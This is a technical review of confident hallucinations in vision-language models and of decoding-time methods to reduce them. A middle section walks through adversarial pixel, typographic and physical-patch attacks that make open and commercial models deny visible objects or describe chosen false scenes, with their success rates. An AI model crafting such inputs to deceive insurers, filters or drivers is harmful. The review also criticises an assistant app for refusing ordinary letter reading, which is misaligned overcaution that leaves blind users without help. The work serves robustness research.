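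Suppose a delivery robot reaches a road in thick fog and uses a vision-language model to check whether a car is ahead. In Fauzan and Surya's fog experiments, most of the models confidently answered "no" to such questions, even when the object was there. A robot that treated that answer as permission to cross could drive into traffic. If the model instead reported a car that wasn't there, the robot would stop unnecessarily, which is safer at a kerb than on a motorway.

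The fog experiments measured the models' answers under controlled conditions, and the collision is inferred from those answers. A vehicle may also have radar or a laser scanner that detects the car, and it can compare many video frames, whereas the models were given one photograph. A test of the danger would have to include these sensors and the video, and measure what the vehicle does.

People already use such models in traffic. One participant in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues used the app to check the light at a pedestrian crossing. About a third of the app's answers to questions about where something was contained false information, although participants asked only about 20 such questions.

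### Documents and insurance claims

An insurer's software might receive a dark photograph of a car together with a form stating that the left headlight is cracked. The photograph doesn't show whether this is true, but the model may report a visible crack because the form mentions one. The software would then use the form as evidence for its own claim. This can happen even when the customer has entered the wrong side by mistake.

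In Basavaraj and Chandel's experiments, models often followed a document that contradicted the photograph, so the first part of this path is realistic. The experiments used everyday photographs rather than insurance claims, so the wrongful payment remains hypothetical.

The diary study offers evidence from real use of document reading, since its text questions included letters and labels. Misreadings would be harder to notice in an automated process than they were for the participants. A program can check whether the items on an invoice add up to the total, but a misread date or policy number may look as valid as the right one.

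### Does expressed doubt change what people do?

A warning can change people's decisions, but it helps only if it appears on the wrong answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle task. In each recording, a person told a vision-language model which piece to place, and the model replied that it had done so. Most participants could not see the board, so they had to rely on the model's words alone.

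With the model's usual message, participants accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell them from right ones (AUROC 0.50). In another version, the message described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt when the move was wrong. Participants then accepted only 36% of the wrong moves but still accepted 74% of the right ones.

The warnings marked moves already known to be wrong, which a real system can't know. When the warnings were instead based on the model's own uncertainty, which separated right from wrong moves little better than chance (AUROC about 0.55), participants deferred to them without making better decisions. This is because if 80 of 100 answers are right and 30 get a warning at random, about 24 of the warnings will be on right answers.

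Blind users can also judge an answer by comparing it with others. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) asked 15 blind people, some with light perception, to point out unreliable claims about nine difficult images. Participants got a single description for some images and, for others, a summary of where nine descriptions from three models agreed and disagreed.

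| | One description | Summary of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.62 |
| Claims flagged per poor-quality image | 0.93 | 3.53 |
| Share of flags that correctly identified a false or unverifiable claim | 75% | 77% |
| Perceived reliability (out of 7) | 5.78 | 3.93 |

The share of correct flags stayed about the same with the summary, so it did more than make participants suspicious of everything. But nine descriptions contain more errors to find than one, so the fivefold rise in flags overstates the improvement. Participants also knew to look for errors, which a person hurrying to read a label may not do. In 94% of cases, they flagged a claim because the descriptions disagreed, so they would probably miss an error that all three models made.

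When people had only one description, their most common reason for distrusting it was a lack of detail. This is a poor defence against confident hallucinations, which can be very detailed. Only five of the 24 flags were for hedged wording.

### When the system says too little

An app could avoid most false statements by refusing difficult questions, but its users would lose information they need. In the diary study, the app often refused to read letters and other text because it treated the content as sensitive. It was inconsistent, refusing to answer one participant's question about eye colour but giving another the full text of a letter about salary payments. A blind person who gets a refusal may have to show private mail to someone else. The app also refused some text it could read while guessing at text it could not, which is the reverse of what users need.

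Models can also fail by leaving things out, which is harder to notice. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, users said the error they met most often was missing information, such as brand names and ingredients. *Playing telephone with generative models* (2025) reports that two models left out significant information when asked to describe a chart for a blind person. When questioned, they replied that it was best practice to keep alt text (the short image labels on web pages) brief, although they had not been asked for alt text. In medicine, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) found that leading models often failed to detect abnormalities, and a missed tumour can delay treatment just as a wrong diagnosis can.

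CHAIR, which counts only false objects, would not penalise any of these omissions. *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark of assistance for blind users, covers both kinds of failure. Its 11 faults include giving a definite answer about a blurred image, leaving out critical information that is visible, and giving advice with no next step. By these rules, if a medicine label has a legible name but a blurred dose, "I can't read this label" is not a good enough answer. A better reply would read out the name, say that the dose is blurred and ask for a closer photograph.

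## Can an attacker cause confident visual errors?

An attacker with full access to an open model can, for almost every image, make it say that a plainly visible object is absent by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Closed commercial models are harder to attack, but in October 2026 researchers chose false scenes and got three of these models to describe them in most tests. These studies scored what the models wrote, not the probabilities the models assigned to it, so "confident" here refers to tone.

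Hallucination becomes a security matter when someone gains from the error. A driver who wants a new headlight gains if an insurer's software reports a crack that isn't there, and a seller of banned goods gains if a marketplace's filter misses them in a photo. Ordinary error rates are a poor guide to this risk because they come from images that weren't chosen to fool the model. An attacker looks for an image that will fool it, and can often try again after a failure. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 20 attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success.

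### What the attacker knows and can change

Security researchers describe an attacker's knowledge, abilities and goal in a threat model. Knowledge usually falls into one of three levels.

| Level of knowledge | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| Full access ("white-box") | The target model itself, including its weights |
| A similar model | A related open model on which to prepare images that may also fool the target, which researchers call transfer |
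| Outputs only | The target's replies to images the attacker sends |

Real attackers may fall between these levels. For example, many products share a publicly available vision encoder, so an attacker may know only that part of a system.

Some attackers can edit the image file, while others can only change the scene in front of the camera. Studies of edited files limit how far each colour value can change. A limit of 4/255, for example, allows a change of four steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or about 1.6% of the range. Anyone who uploads their own pictures can make such edits. Someone who wants to fool a passing car's camera has to put something in the street that works from different distances and angles.

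Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model's description is wrong in any way, which is enough to hide a weapon. A targeted attack has to produce a particular false description, such as "cracked headlight".

### Attacks with full access

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, asked four open models (LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL) about an object that was present in each of 518 images from POPE. On the original images, the models wrongly denied the object between 0.3% and 6.7% of the time. After pixel changes of at most 4/255, they denied it at least 99% of the time. The experiment does not show how easily an attacker could make these models report an absent object. The researchers acknowledge that their altered images transfer poorly to other models, which limits real attacks.

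Replacing one object with another is harder. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) altered photographs so that Qwen3-VL would identify the main object of a different photograph, such as a cat instead of a dog. They counted an attack as a complete success only if, in separate conversations, the model named the cat as the main object, answered that there was a cat and answered that there was no dog. Changes of up to 4/255 achieved this for 38% of 469 image pairs. The model confirmed the false object in 81% of cases, so a test with only that question would have made the attack look about twice as successful.

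Failed replacements could still mislead, because the model often merged the two pictures into one plausible scene, with the false object in the real setting. A reader would have little reason to suspect such a description.

The researchers did not require the altered images to work on other models or to survive the compression and resizing that many websites apply to uploads. They describe their result as what the substitution alone requires, not what a ready-to-use attack would require. Their method also failed to converge on LLaVA-1.5.

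*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, August 2026) reports that the small open model Granite-Vision described an altered picture of a tank as "an ambulance", although the picture looked the same as the original. This is only one example, but the paper's larger experiment shows how much the attacker's goal matters. The researchers, two of whom work at the defence company Thales, paired 1,000 photographs at random with others and assumed that the attacker knew only the vision encoder. The results below are for changes of up to 5% of the colour range, or about 13/255.

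| Model | Gave the chosen false description | Gave any wrong description |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9% | 94% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2% | 93% |

Zini and colleagues call Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust to targeted attacks, but that conclusion applies only to their method. Wang, Wang and colleagues had full access to Phi-3, an earlier model in the same family, and made it deny visible objects almost every time. A low success rate can mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was weak.

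### Attacks on closed models

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on commercial models. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used open models to prepare 100 altered images, each meant to make a model describe a different, randomly chosen picture. They then sent the images to OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. An automatic judge scored how closely each model's description matched a description of the chosen picture, from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.3 counted as success.

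| Model | Changes up to 4/255 | Up to 8/255 | Up to 16/255 | Up to 16/255, score of at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26% | 82% | 97% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11% | 46% | 85% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 5% or less | 70% | 11% |

Human judgement supports the 0.3 threshold, even though it sounds lenient. Three people checked 300 replies without seeing the automatic verdicts, and their majority decision matched the judge's in 94% of cases. The false descriptions usually got the general subject of the other picture right but its details wrong. Between 78% and 91% included at least one of three keywords for that picture, but only 13% to 22% included all three.

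For the results in the table, the researchers used the target model's replies to guide the attack. When they sent it no images beforehand, they still succeeded in 93%, 81% and 64% of cases at 16/255, so blocking accounts that send suspicious test images would remove little of the risk. Extended thinking did not help much either, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 was fooled 60% of the time with it and 64% without it.

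Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage in the Eyes*, aimed more broadly to increase hallucinations of any kind in image descriptions. The study is unrelated to the Stanford work on missing images. GPT-4 checked each sentence against human annotations of the image. On four open models from 2023, the share of hallucinated sentences typically rose by about three to six percentage points, from a starting level above 50%. Images prepared on one model often affected another. In the largest case, images made with LLaVA-1.5 raised the share of hallucinated words in descriptions by Shikra, another open model, from 53% to 66%. The increases for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash were only about 3% and 5%.

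Random noise of the same strength had no consistent effect on the four open models, so the harm came from the pattern of the changes rather than a loss of image quality. A filter that rejects blurred or noisy pictures would probably miss the altered images.

### Changing the scene

In a typographic attack, misleading text in the picture causes the model to misidentify an object, such as an apple labeled with the name of something else. The attack requires no technical skill or access to the model, and an attacker who can't edit the image file may still be able to place the text in the scene by writing it on paper. *SCAM* (2025) tested models on photographs of real scenes containing such text and found that they remained vulnerable. Pairing the vision encoder with a larger language model helped, but total model size did not predict robustness. In early experiments, replacing LLaVA's vision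 encoder with a more robust one did not reliably protect the whole system.

*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes patches that an attacker could print and place along a road to deceive a driving system. Zini and colleagues cite an earlier driving study in which an attack changed the vehicle's path in 70% of physical trials. Physical attacks can therefore work, but the percentage does not measure how their success varies with speed, distance or light. The pixel results above cannot replace physical trials, because a change of a few colour steps may be lost when the image is printed and photographed again.

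### Weak evidence and planted evidence

When visual evidence is weak, the model relies on its language prior. When an attacker plants evidence, the image does provide information, but that information is false. The model may write the same wrong sentence in both cases.

*Do Not Leave a Gap* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2026) compared two ways of hiding objects from LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, three open models from 2023. Covering an object removed the evidence for it, and the models sometimes described something else in its place. When chickens beside a fence were blurred or covered, for example, a model described dogs or cows. The paper's own method alters the pixels so that the model treats the object as background. On 1,000 photographs, this method removed the object from 92% to 98% of descriptions. The reported hallucination rate was 14% to 19%, compared with 45% to 59% when the object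 was covered.

The paper's "hallucination rate" may actually be the share of originally mentioned objects that disappeared from the new description. The paper also reports the share that the new description keeps, and in 23 of the 24 attack results the two figures add up to exactly 1. That should rarely happen, because the paper defines them as fractions of different totals. The examples still show that models can invent something to fill a gap, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

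The distinction matters because many remedies amplify the image's effect on the answer, including the effect of any false evidence in it. Suppose someone alters a photograph of an intact headlight so that it adds 2 to the log-odds of "cracked", as in the knife example. Without the photograph, the model's log-odds of "cracked" are −3, a probability of about 5%. These figures are invented. The last column shows the result of tripling the image's contribution.

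| Claim (false in both cases) | Expectation without the image | Image's contribution | Normal probability | Probability after tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There is a knife" (dark photograph) | +2.2 | −0.3 | 87% | 79% |
| "The headlight is cracked" (altered photograph) | −3 | +2 | 27% | 95% |

Tripling helps slightly with the dark photograph, but it changes the model's answer for the altered photograph from a correct "no" to a confident "yes". The prior had kept the model from making this error, because most headlights are intact.

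An answer based on planted evidence can also pass the test of removing the image to see whether the answer changes. A false report of a cracked headlight, for example, would disappear without the photograph, so it would count as well grounded. A new photograph from a trusted camera would expose altered pixels, but not a misleading sign in the scene.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) show in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* that an attacker can also manipulate confidence scores through the image, so a confidence gate is not a complete defence.

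### Does relying more on the image backfire?

Studies of typographic attacks, which place misleading text in images, offer indirect evidence that an attacker can cause confident visual errors. These studies examined CLIP, a model that matches images with text and serves as the vision encoder in LLaVA-1.5 and many other systems. *Dyslexify* (2025) identified the parts of CLIP that pass on written words. When those parts attended more to the image patches, CLIP became more likely to choose the misleading label. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) shifted such parts' attention away from the patches, which improved recognition under attack by up to 46.9% and reduced accuracy on general images by at most 1%. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that a similar change to the encoders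 of several large vision-language models helped them answer questions about images with misleading text.

These changes affect a few components that read text, so they do not show that a model should trust the whole image less. They also act inside the vision encoder rather than on the choice of words.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested two decoding-time methods under attack. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) favours words that are more probable given the original image than given a distorted copy. OPERA uses beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and selects the most probable, and penalises an attention pattern associated with hallucination. The table gives the share of hallucinated words in image descriptions.

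| Model and method | Original images | Altered images (up to 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, beam search only | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5, OPERA | 51.9% | 58.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, VCD | 53.6% | 65.0% |
| MiniGPT-4, beam search only | 62.8% | 68.0% |
| MiniGPT-4, OPERA | 45.8% | 61.8% |

The attack removed much of the methods' benefit. VCD's advantage over beam search fell from 18 percentage points to 10, and OPERA's advantage on MiniGPT-4 fell from 17 to 6. The researchers conclude that the attack returned hallucination to the level seen without a defence, which is about right for OPERA on MiniGPT-4, but on LLaVA-1.5 hallucination stayed well below that level with both methods. In every case, the attacked model still hallucinated less with the method than without it.

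This directly tests decoding methods under attack, but not the headlight problem. The attack was designed to make descriptions drift from the image, so a method that strengthens the image's influence could be expected to help. To test planted evidence, researchers would need to compare the model's answers with and without VCD on pictures altered to show a chosen false object, such as those by Zhang and colleagues. None of these attack studies reports that comparison, so the claim that amplifying the image would make such errors worse remains a prediction.

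## How do decoding-time methods try to prevent hallucination?

A decoding-time method changes how a model scores or chooses its next token, without retraining the model. Some methods run the model a second time on a deliberately degraded input and compare the two sets of scores. Others increase the model's attention to parts of the image, or check how well the image supports each candidate word. In their developers' own tests on LLaVA-1.5, four recent methods lowered CHAIR-S, the share of captions with a hallucinated object, by about 5 to 17 percentage points. But comparing two runs helps little when the original photograph is already poor, and these methods can do little or nothing to change a word that the model scores far above the alternatives.

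### Contrastive decoding

Deliberately spoiling an image should make words that depend on it less probable, while words that come from the language prior should stay about as probable as before. Contrastive decoding uses this difference to favour words that depend on the image. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which repeats five steps for each token.

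1. The model scores every candidate token using the original image v, which gives the logits z(v).
2. It scores them again using a spoiled image v*, with the same question and the same text so far, which gives z(v*).
3. VCD discards every token whose probability in the original run is less than β times that of the most probable token.
4. It combines the two scores of each remaining token and turns the results into probabilities with the softmax function.
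5. The chosen token goes into both runs, and the process starts again.

The formula for the combined score is

score = (1 + α) · z(v) − α · z(v*)

A larger α gives a stronger contrast. Leng and colleagues used α = 1 and β = 0.1.

The cut in step 3 keeps out nonsense words. Suppose "zebra" has a logit of −4 given a photograph of a dinner table and −13 given the spoiled copy. Its combined score would be 2 × (−4) + 13 = 5, which could be higher than the score of every sensible word. With β = 0.1, the cut removes any token whose logit in the original run is more than 2.3 below the highest, so "zebra" never reaches step 4.

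A little algebra shows what the contrast amplifies. For two candidate words, let P be the difference in logits that the language prior produces, E the amount the original image adds to it, and E* the amount the spoiled image still adds. The combined difference is

(1 + α)(P + E) − α(P + E*) = P + E + α(E − E*)

The method therefore adds α times the evidence that spoiling the image removed. If spoiling removes all of the image's evidence, setting α to 1 doubles the image's contribution.

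### A worked example

Suppose a model is describing a table with a fork and no knife, and the only candidates for its next word are "fork" and "knife". The logits below are invented, and α is 1.

| Run | Fork | Knife | More probable word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiled image | 1.0 | 2.4 | Knife (80%) |
| Clear image, ordinary decoding | 2.0 | 2.5 | Knife (62%) |
| Clear image, with contrast | 3.0 | 2.6 | Fork (60%) |
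| Weak image, ordinary decoding | 1.2 | 2.5 | Knife (79%) |
| Weak image, with contrast | 1.4 | 2.6 | Knife (77%) |

Distorting the clear image lowers the score of "fork" by 1 point and "knife" by only 0.1, so the contrast moves the real object ahead. Distorting the weak image lowers "fork" by only 0.2, because that image held little evidence of the fork to begin with. The model therefore still chooses the false "knife", with almost the same probability. α would have to exceed 13 to reverse this result, and at that strength small random differences between the two runs would determine the word.

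### Four ways to spoil the second run

Contrastive methods differ mainly in what they take away from the second run.

| Method | What the second run receives | Strength of the contrast |
|---|---|---|
| VCD | The image with random noise added | Fixed |
| ICD | The same image with a misleading instruction | Fixed |
| SID | Only the least useful image vectors | Fixed |
| M3ID | No image | Grows as the text gets longer |

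VCD adds Gaussian noise, a random change to every pixel, in many small steps. In Leng and colleagues' example, a photograph of a black banana, "black" becomes less probable as the noise increases, while "yellow" and "green", the usual colours of bananas, become more probable. They also found that noise made models more likely to report absent objects that are common in the training images or often appear beside the objects in the picture. Subtracting the noisy run's output is meant to remove these biases. In tests on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL, all from 2023, VCD raised the F1 score on POPE by up to 7.4 points over ordinary sampling.

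Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) changes the instruction instead of the image. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) put a phrase such as "You are a confused object detector" before the instruction in the second run. This works best in models such as InstructBLIP, whose connecting network uses the instruction when extracting information from the image, so a misleading instruction changes what the language model receives. Prefixes meant to make the model more confident also increased hallucination, though less than discouraging ones did.

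ICD scores each token by z − λz*, where z* comes from the misleading instruction. This is almost the same formula as VCD's, since

(1 + α)z − αz* = (1 + α) × [z − (α / (1 + α)) z*]

If both methods used the same second run, ICD with λ = 0.5 would rank tokens exactly as VCD does with α = 1. On POPE's adversarial questions about COCO photographs, ICD raised InstructBLIP's accuracy from 75.8% to 80.9% and MiniGPT-4's from 59.4% to 64.4%. With VCD, their accuracies were 79.6% and 62.1%.

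Self-introspective decoding (SID), by Huo, Xu and colleagues, makes the change inside the model. It ranks the image vectors by how important they are to the text so far and keeps only the least important ones for the second run. The model still receives real pieces of the picture, such as patches of wall or tablecloth, but little information about the main objects. The second run also has fewer vectors to process.

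M3ID (Favero and colleagues) contrasts the model's predictions with and without the image, and strengthens that contrast with each token to offset the image's fading influence. Suppose the contrast strength α rises steadily from 0 at the first token to 1 at the fiftieth. With the clear photograph in the worked example, "knife" would still score highest early in the caption, and "fork" would score highest from about the 28th token.

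In a later comparison on LLaVA-1.5, M3ID helped with shorter captions but had little or no benefit in longer ones, where one would expect it to help most. *ONLY* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that M3ID lowered CHAIR-S from 26.2% to 21.4% when captions could have up to 64 tokens. With up to 128 tokens, ordinary decoding scored 55.0%, while M3ID scored 56.6% in one of the paper's tables and 54.4% in another.

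### Comparing two predictions in a single run

Running the model a second time roughly doubles the time per token. Wan and colleagues measured VCD at 2.01 times the normal time and developed ONLY to avoid most of the extra time. ONLY produces its second prediction by adding one attention layer to the normal run.

An attention layer has several heads, each of which spreads its attention over the earlier tokens differently. For each head, ONLY divides how widely attention is spread over the text by how widely it is spread over the image. In an extra layer, it switches off the heads with a below-average ratio, which produces a prediction that leans towards the text. If this prediction differs enough from the normal one, ONLY contrasts the two with α = 1. If they are similar, it adds three times the text-leaning logits to the normal ones.

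The addition can make the model more confident without any new evidence. If the two predictions are identical, the result is four times the original logits. A 62% preference for "knife" would become 88%, the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature to 0.25. Wan and colleagues compared ONLY with ordinary sampling, so part of its advantage may come from drawing improbable tokens less often. A comparison with low-temperature sampling would also have been useful.

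Two later papers that propose rival methods, *See Only When Needed* (Lei, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) and *Contrast Where It Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also report tests of VCD and ONLY. The table gives CHAIR-S for LLaVA-1.5. Captions were limited to 128 tokens in the top three rows and 512 in the last.

| Tests by | Ordinary decoding | VCD | ONLY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 55.0% | 54.4% | 49.8% |
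| Lei and colleagues | 56.6% | 59.6% | 48.4% |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | 53.0% | 58.8% | 54.6% |
| *ReWEIGH the Evidence* | 52.6% | 59.0% | Not tested |

VCD increased the share of captions with a hallucination in three of the four comparisons. The last row overstates the harm because VCD sampled its tokens while the baseline used greedy decoding. Li, Wang and colleagues used the same sampling settings for both and still found an increase of almost six points. In their test, VCD's captions also named more of the objects that were present (75.9%, compared with 71.1% for the baseline), with no change in length. VCD seems to make captions mention more objects, both real and hallucinated.

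The method called ONLY helped in two of its three comparisons. It took 1.07 times the normal time in its developers' test and 1.30 times in the one by Lei and colleagues. Every team in the table had a competing method to promote, but audits, including *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025), also cast doubt on the gains from contrastive decoding.

### Directing attention to relevant regions

Attention methods change how much the model draws on the image as it computes the next token. An earlier method, PAI, increases attention to every part of the image. Lei and colleagues argue that this also increases attention to irrelevant regions, and propose context-aware attention intervention (CAI), which acts only in late layers and only when the model is uncertain.

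1. In the lowest layer, CAI compares the current token's internal vector with the vector of each image patch. It turns each similarity into a weight w.
2. From a chosen late layer onwards, it works out which token each layer would predict and how widely the probability is spread. In one test on LLaVA-1.5, starting at layer 27 worked best.
3. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, it raises the attention scores of the image patches in the next layer.

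The new attention score of a patch is

new score = old score + |old score| × w

The choice of regions is less selective than this description suggests, because even the least relevant patch's score rises by at least 27% of its absolute value. The similarity always lies between −1 and 1, so the sigmoid that produces w gives weights from 0.27 to 0.73.

CAI can also add a contrast with a run that receives no image. Lei and colleagues tested CAI on LLaVA-1.5 with and without this step. The POPE column covers questions about images from A-OKVQA, one of POPE's three collections.

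| Method | CHAIR-S | POPE accuracy | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 56.6% | 74.8% | 1.00× |
| VCD | 59.6% | 75.9% | 2.40× |
| PAI, attention only | 54.8% | 74.6% | 1.02× |
| CAI, attention only | 43.6% | 77.1% | 1.03× |
| CAI with contrast | 39.6% | 83.7% | 1.47× |

For captions, the attention step accounts for 13 of the 17 points of improvement and adds almost no time. This supports acting selectively, since PAI's uniform increase gained less than two points. Lei and colleagues conclude that the attention step is the main source of CAI's gains, but in their POPE results it added 2.3 points and the contrast added another 6.5.

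The 17 points may be less impressive than they look. Lei and colleagues tuned CAI, partly on POPE questions, but ran the competing methods with default settings. They do not say whether ordinary decoding was greedy or sampled, though its scores are close to those in studies that sampled. They also omit caption length and the number of real objects mentioned from their CHAIR comparison, so readers cannot tell whether CAI made captions less complete. On InstructBLIP, CAI lowered CHAIR-S only from 54.2% to 52.8%.

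### The plane that CAI missed

Lei and colleagues report a failure case in which a model, asked to describe an image in detail, mentioned a plane that was not there. The entropy stayed below the threshold in one layer after another, so CAI never acted. They call this a confident hallucination and accept that any method triggered by uncertainty will have the same weakness.

The threshold can be so low that CAI skips only tokens the model is almost certain about. On one set of POPE questions, the best value was 0.1, which corresponds to a split of about 98% to 2% between two possible answers. The 87% "yes" about the knife in the dark photograph would have triggered CAI, while a 99% "yes" would not.

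As a safeguard, Lei and colleagues suggest the optional contrast with text alone. It scores a token by

λ × p(with image) − (λ − 1) × p(text alone)

The recommended setting is λ = 3 when accuracy matters most. Suppose the false "plane" has a probability of 90% with the image and 100% from the text alone, which is the text-only probability that lowers its score most. Its score is 3 × 0.9 − 2 × 1 = 0.7. The other tokens share the remaining 10%, so none can score more than 0.3, and "plane" is still chosen. As printed, the formula with λ = 3 cannot change any choice whose probability with the image is above 83%. It may help with moderately confident errors, but not with the more confident ones that CAI's entropy test misses.

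### Comparing a word's support with its usual level

*ReWEIGH the Evidence* introduces ReWEIGH, which measures how strongly the image supports each candidate word, whether or not the model is uncertain. It uses the logit lens, which turns an image vector into scores for words. ReWEIGH ranks the whole vocabulary by these scores at each position in the image, then averages the reciprocal of a word's rank over all positions. A word ranked 1st, 10th and 100th at three positions would have a support of (1 + 0.1 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.37.

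Ranking words by probability makes positions comparable, because the same probability can mean different levels of support depending on whether the model concentrates its probability on a single word or spreads it out. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the probability of the tenth-ranked word typically differed about 14-fold between positions at the high and low ends of the range.

Words differ as well, because some rank high in almost any picture. ReWEIGH therefore runs the model on 500 ordinary photographs in advance and records the typical support for each word at the moments when it was a plausible next token. When the model later considers "knife", ReWEIGH compares the support in the current image with the usual level for "knife":

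penalty = maximum penalty × (usual support − current support) / common unit

The penalty is limited to between zero and a maximum, which is 1.1 logits for LLaVA-1.5. For example, if the usual support is 0.0060 and the current support is 0.0044, the shortfall is 0.0016. That is half the common unit of 0.0032, so the penalty is half the maximum, or 0.55 logits. Replacing the separate reference levels with a single one for all words raised CHAIR-S to 58.4%, which is worse than not using the method.

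With greedy decoding, ReWEIGH lowered CHAIR-S from 52.6% to 44.8% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 31.6% to 25.4% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The F1 score for objects, which falls if a caption leaves out real ones, rose slightly on both models. CHAIR-S fell on all 11 models tested, the largest with 32 billion parameters. ReWEIGH added an average of 1.3% to the time per token, or 2.4% including the initial measurement of the image.

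The support measure can expose some errors that output confidence misses. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* found 52 hallucinations in the quarter of object mentions where LLaVA-1.5 was most confident. Half of these fell short of their usual support by at least 1.18 units, enough for the full penalty, while the typical real object had no shortfall. The gap was much smaller on Qwen2.5-VL-7B (0.10 against 0), though that comparison included only 20 hallucinations.

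Part of ReWEIGH's effect does not depend on the current image. When the researchers gave LLaVA-1.5 the support values from a different image, CHAIR-S still fell from 52.6% to 50.2%, about a third of the full improvement. The method also changes what the rest of a caption describes, and on the test captions it removed 329 hallucinated mentions but introduced 198 new ones.

ReWEIGH is likely to work less well on poor photographs because its reference levels come from ordinary pictures. In a dark picture, the support for a fork that is there may fall below its usual level, just as the support for a knife that isn't there does. If both words got the same penalty, their order would not change. ReWEIGH also can only adjust a word that has a stable reference, and for Qwen2.5-VL-7B that was 7,028 of the vocabulary's 151,665 tokens, so rare objects are probably the least protected.

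### Guiding both runs to the same evidence

Contrastive methods assume that a false word remains likely when the image is distorted, but this assumption fails when the model has misread something in the picture. Li, Wang and colleagues tested how often that happens by asking LLaVA-1.5-7B 1,500 questions about absent objects. The model wrongly answered "yes" to 453 of them. For 136 of these errors, they covered the object in the picture that the model attended to most, and separately a control area of the same size. Covering the object corrected 23.5% of these 136 errors, compared with 2.2% for the control area.

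Wang, Yang and colleagues attributed about two-thirds of false objects in captions to misread regions, but their masking test had no such control. This experiment suggests that misread regions cause roughly a fifth of the false answers. The estimates may differ partly because the tasks differ and because covering one object would miss an error that several regions support. Whatever the true share, noise in VCD's second run would weaken a false answer that comes from a misread region, so the contrast would strengthen that answer.

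Li, Wang and colleagues propose visual evidence-guided decoding (VEGD), which first tries to locate the image region that matters to the question. It selects six middle-layer attention heads that attend strongly to the image and concentrate on a compact area. It combines their attention into a map and covers the highlighted region in a copy of the image. As the model generates its answer, VEGD runs it on both the original and the covered copy, directing attention to the same location in each so that the second run cannot draw on other parts of the image for support.

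The map often highlights the wrong location. When the object was present, the map's highest point fell inside the object's box 63% of the time, compared with 28% for a simple average of all heads. When the object is absent, the map tends to highlight something similar, such as a motorcycle when the question is about a bicycle.

VEGD then combines the two runs according to how much their probabilities differ. If the total variation distance is at least 0.5 (for a yes-or-no question, this distance is the difference between the two probabilities of "yes"), it subtracts as VCD does, with α = 1. Otherwise it adds three times the logits of the run with the covered region. On a yes-or-no question, the subtraction cannot reverse the main run's preferred answer. A reversal would require the second run to give that answer a probability at least 50 percentage points higher than the main run does, and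 the main run already gives it at least 50%. Any reversal must therefore come from the addition or the redirected attention.

This matters when the evidence is weak. Suppose the log-odds of "yes, there is a bicycle" are +0.8 with the full picture and −0.5 with the region covered. The probabilities are 69% and 38%, so VEGD adds the logits:

0.8 + 3 × (−0.5) = −0.7

The answer changes to "no", which is right if the region shows a motorcycle that the model mistook for a bicycle, but wrong if it shows a real bicycle in poor light. The calculation is the same in both cases. The POPE results fit this pattern, since VEGD mainly reduced false "yes" answers. For InstructBLIP on COCO photographs, precision rose from 74.9% to 87.6%, while recall, calculated from the published F1 scores, fell from about 84.5% to 82%.

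Compared with sampling at a temperature of 1, VEGD lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 53.0% to 48.4%, and the captions named more real objects. Li, Wang and colleagues also tested five newer models. With captions of up to 128 tokens, CHAIR-S fell from 31.2% to 26.2% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but only from 31.8% to 31.2% on InternVL3-9B. Like ONLY, VEGD strengthens the model's preferences when its two predictions agree, so sampling at a lower temperature would be a fairer baseline. It also needs two runs for every token and one more to build the map, so it is much slower than ReWEIGH.

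### A separate correction for each medical term

Applying the same strength of contrast to every word can reduce accuracy on medical images. Kolli and colleagues tested VCD on three medical models and two question sets. VCD was less accurate than greedy decoding in five of the six combinations, by up to 5.9 points. They suggest that medical answers are short and depend on exact terms, so an aggressive correction can easily replace the right term.

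Their own method, VGS-Decoding, also runs the model on a noisy copy of the image. It gives each token a visual grounding score, where p is the token's probability with the original image and p* its probability with the noisy one:

VGS = (p − p*) / (p + p*)

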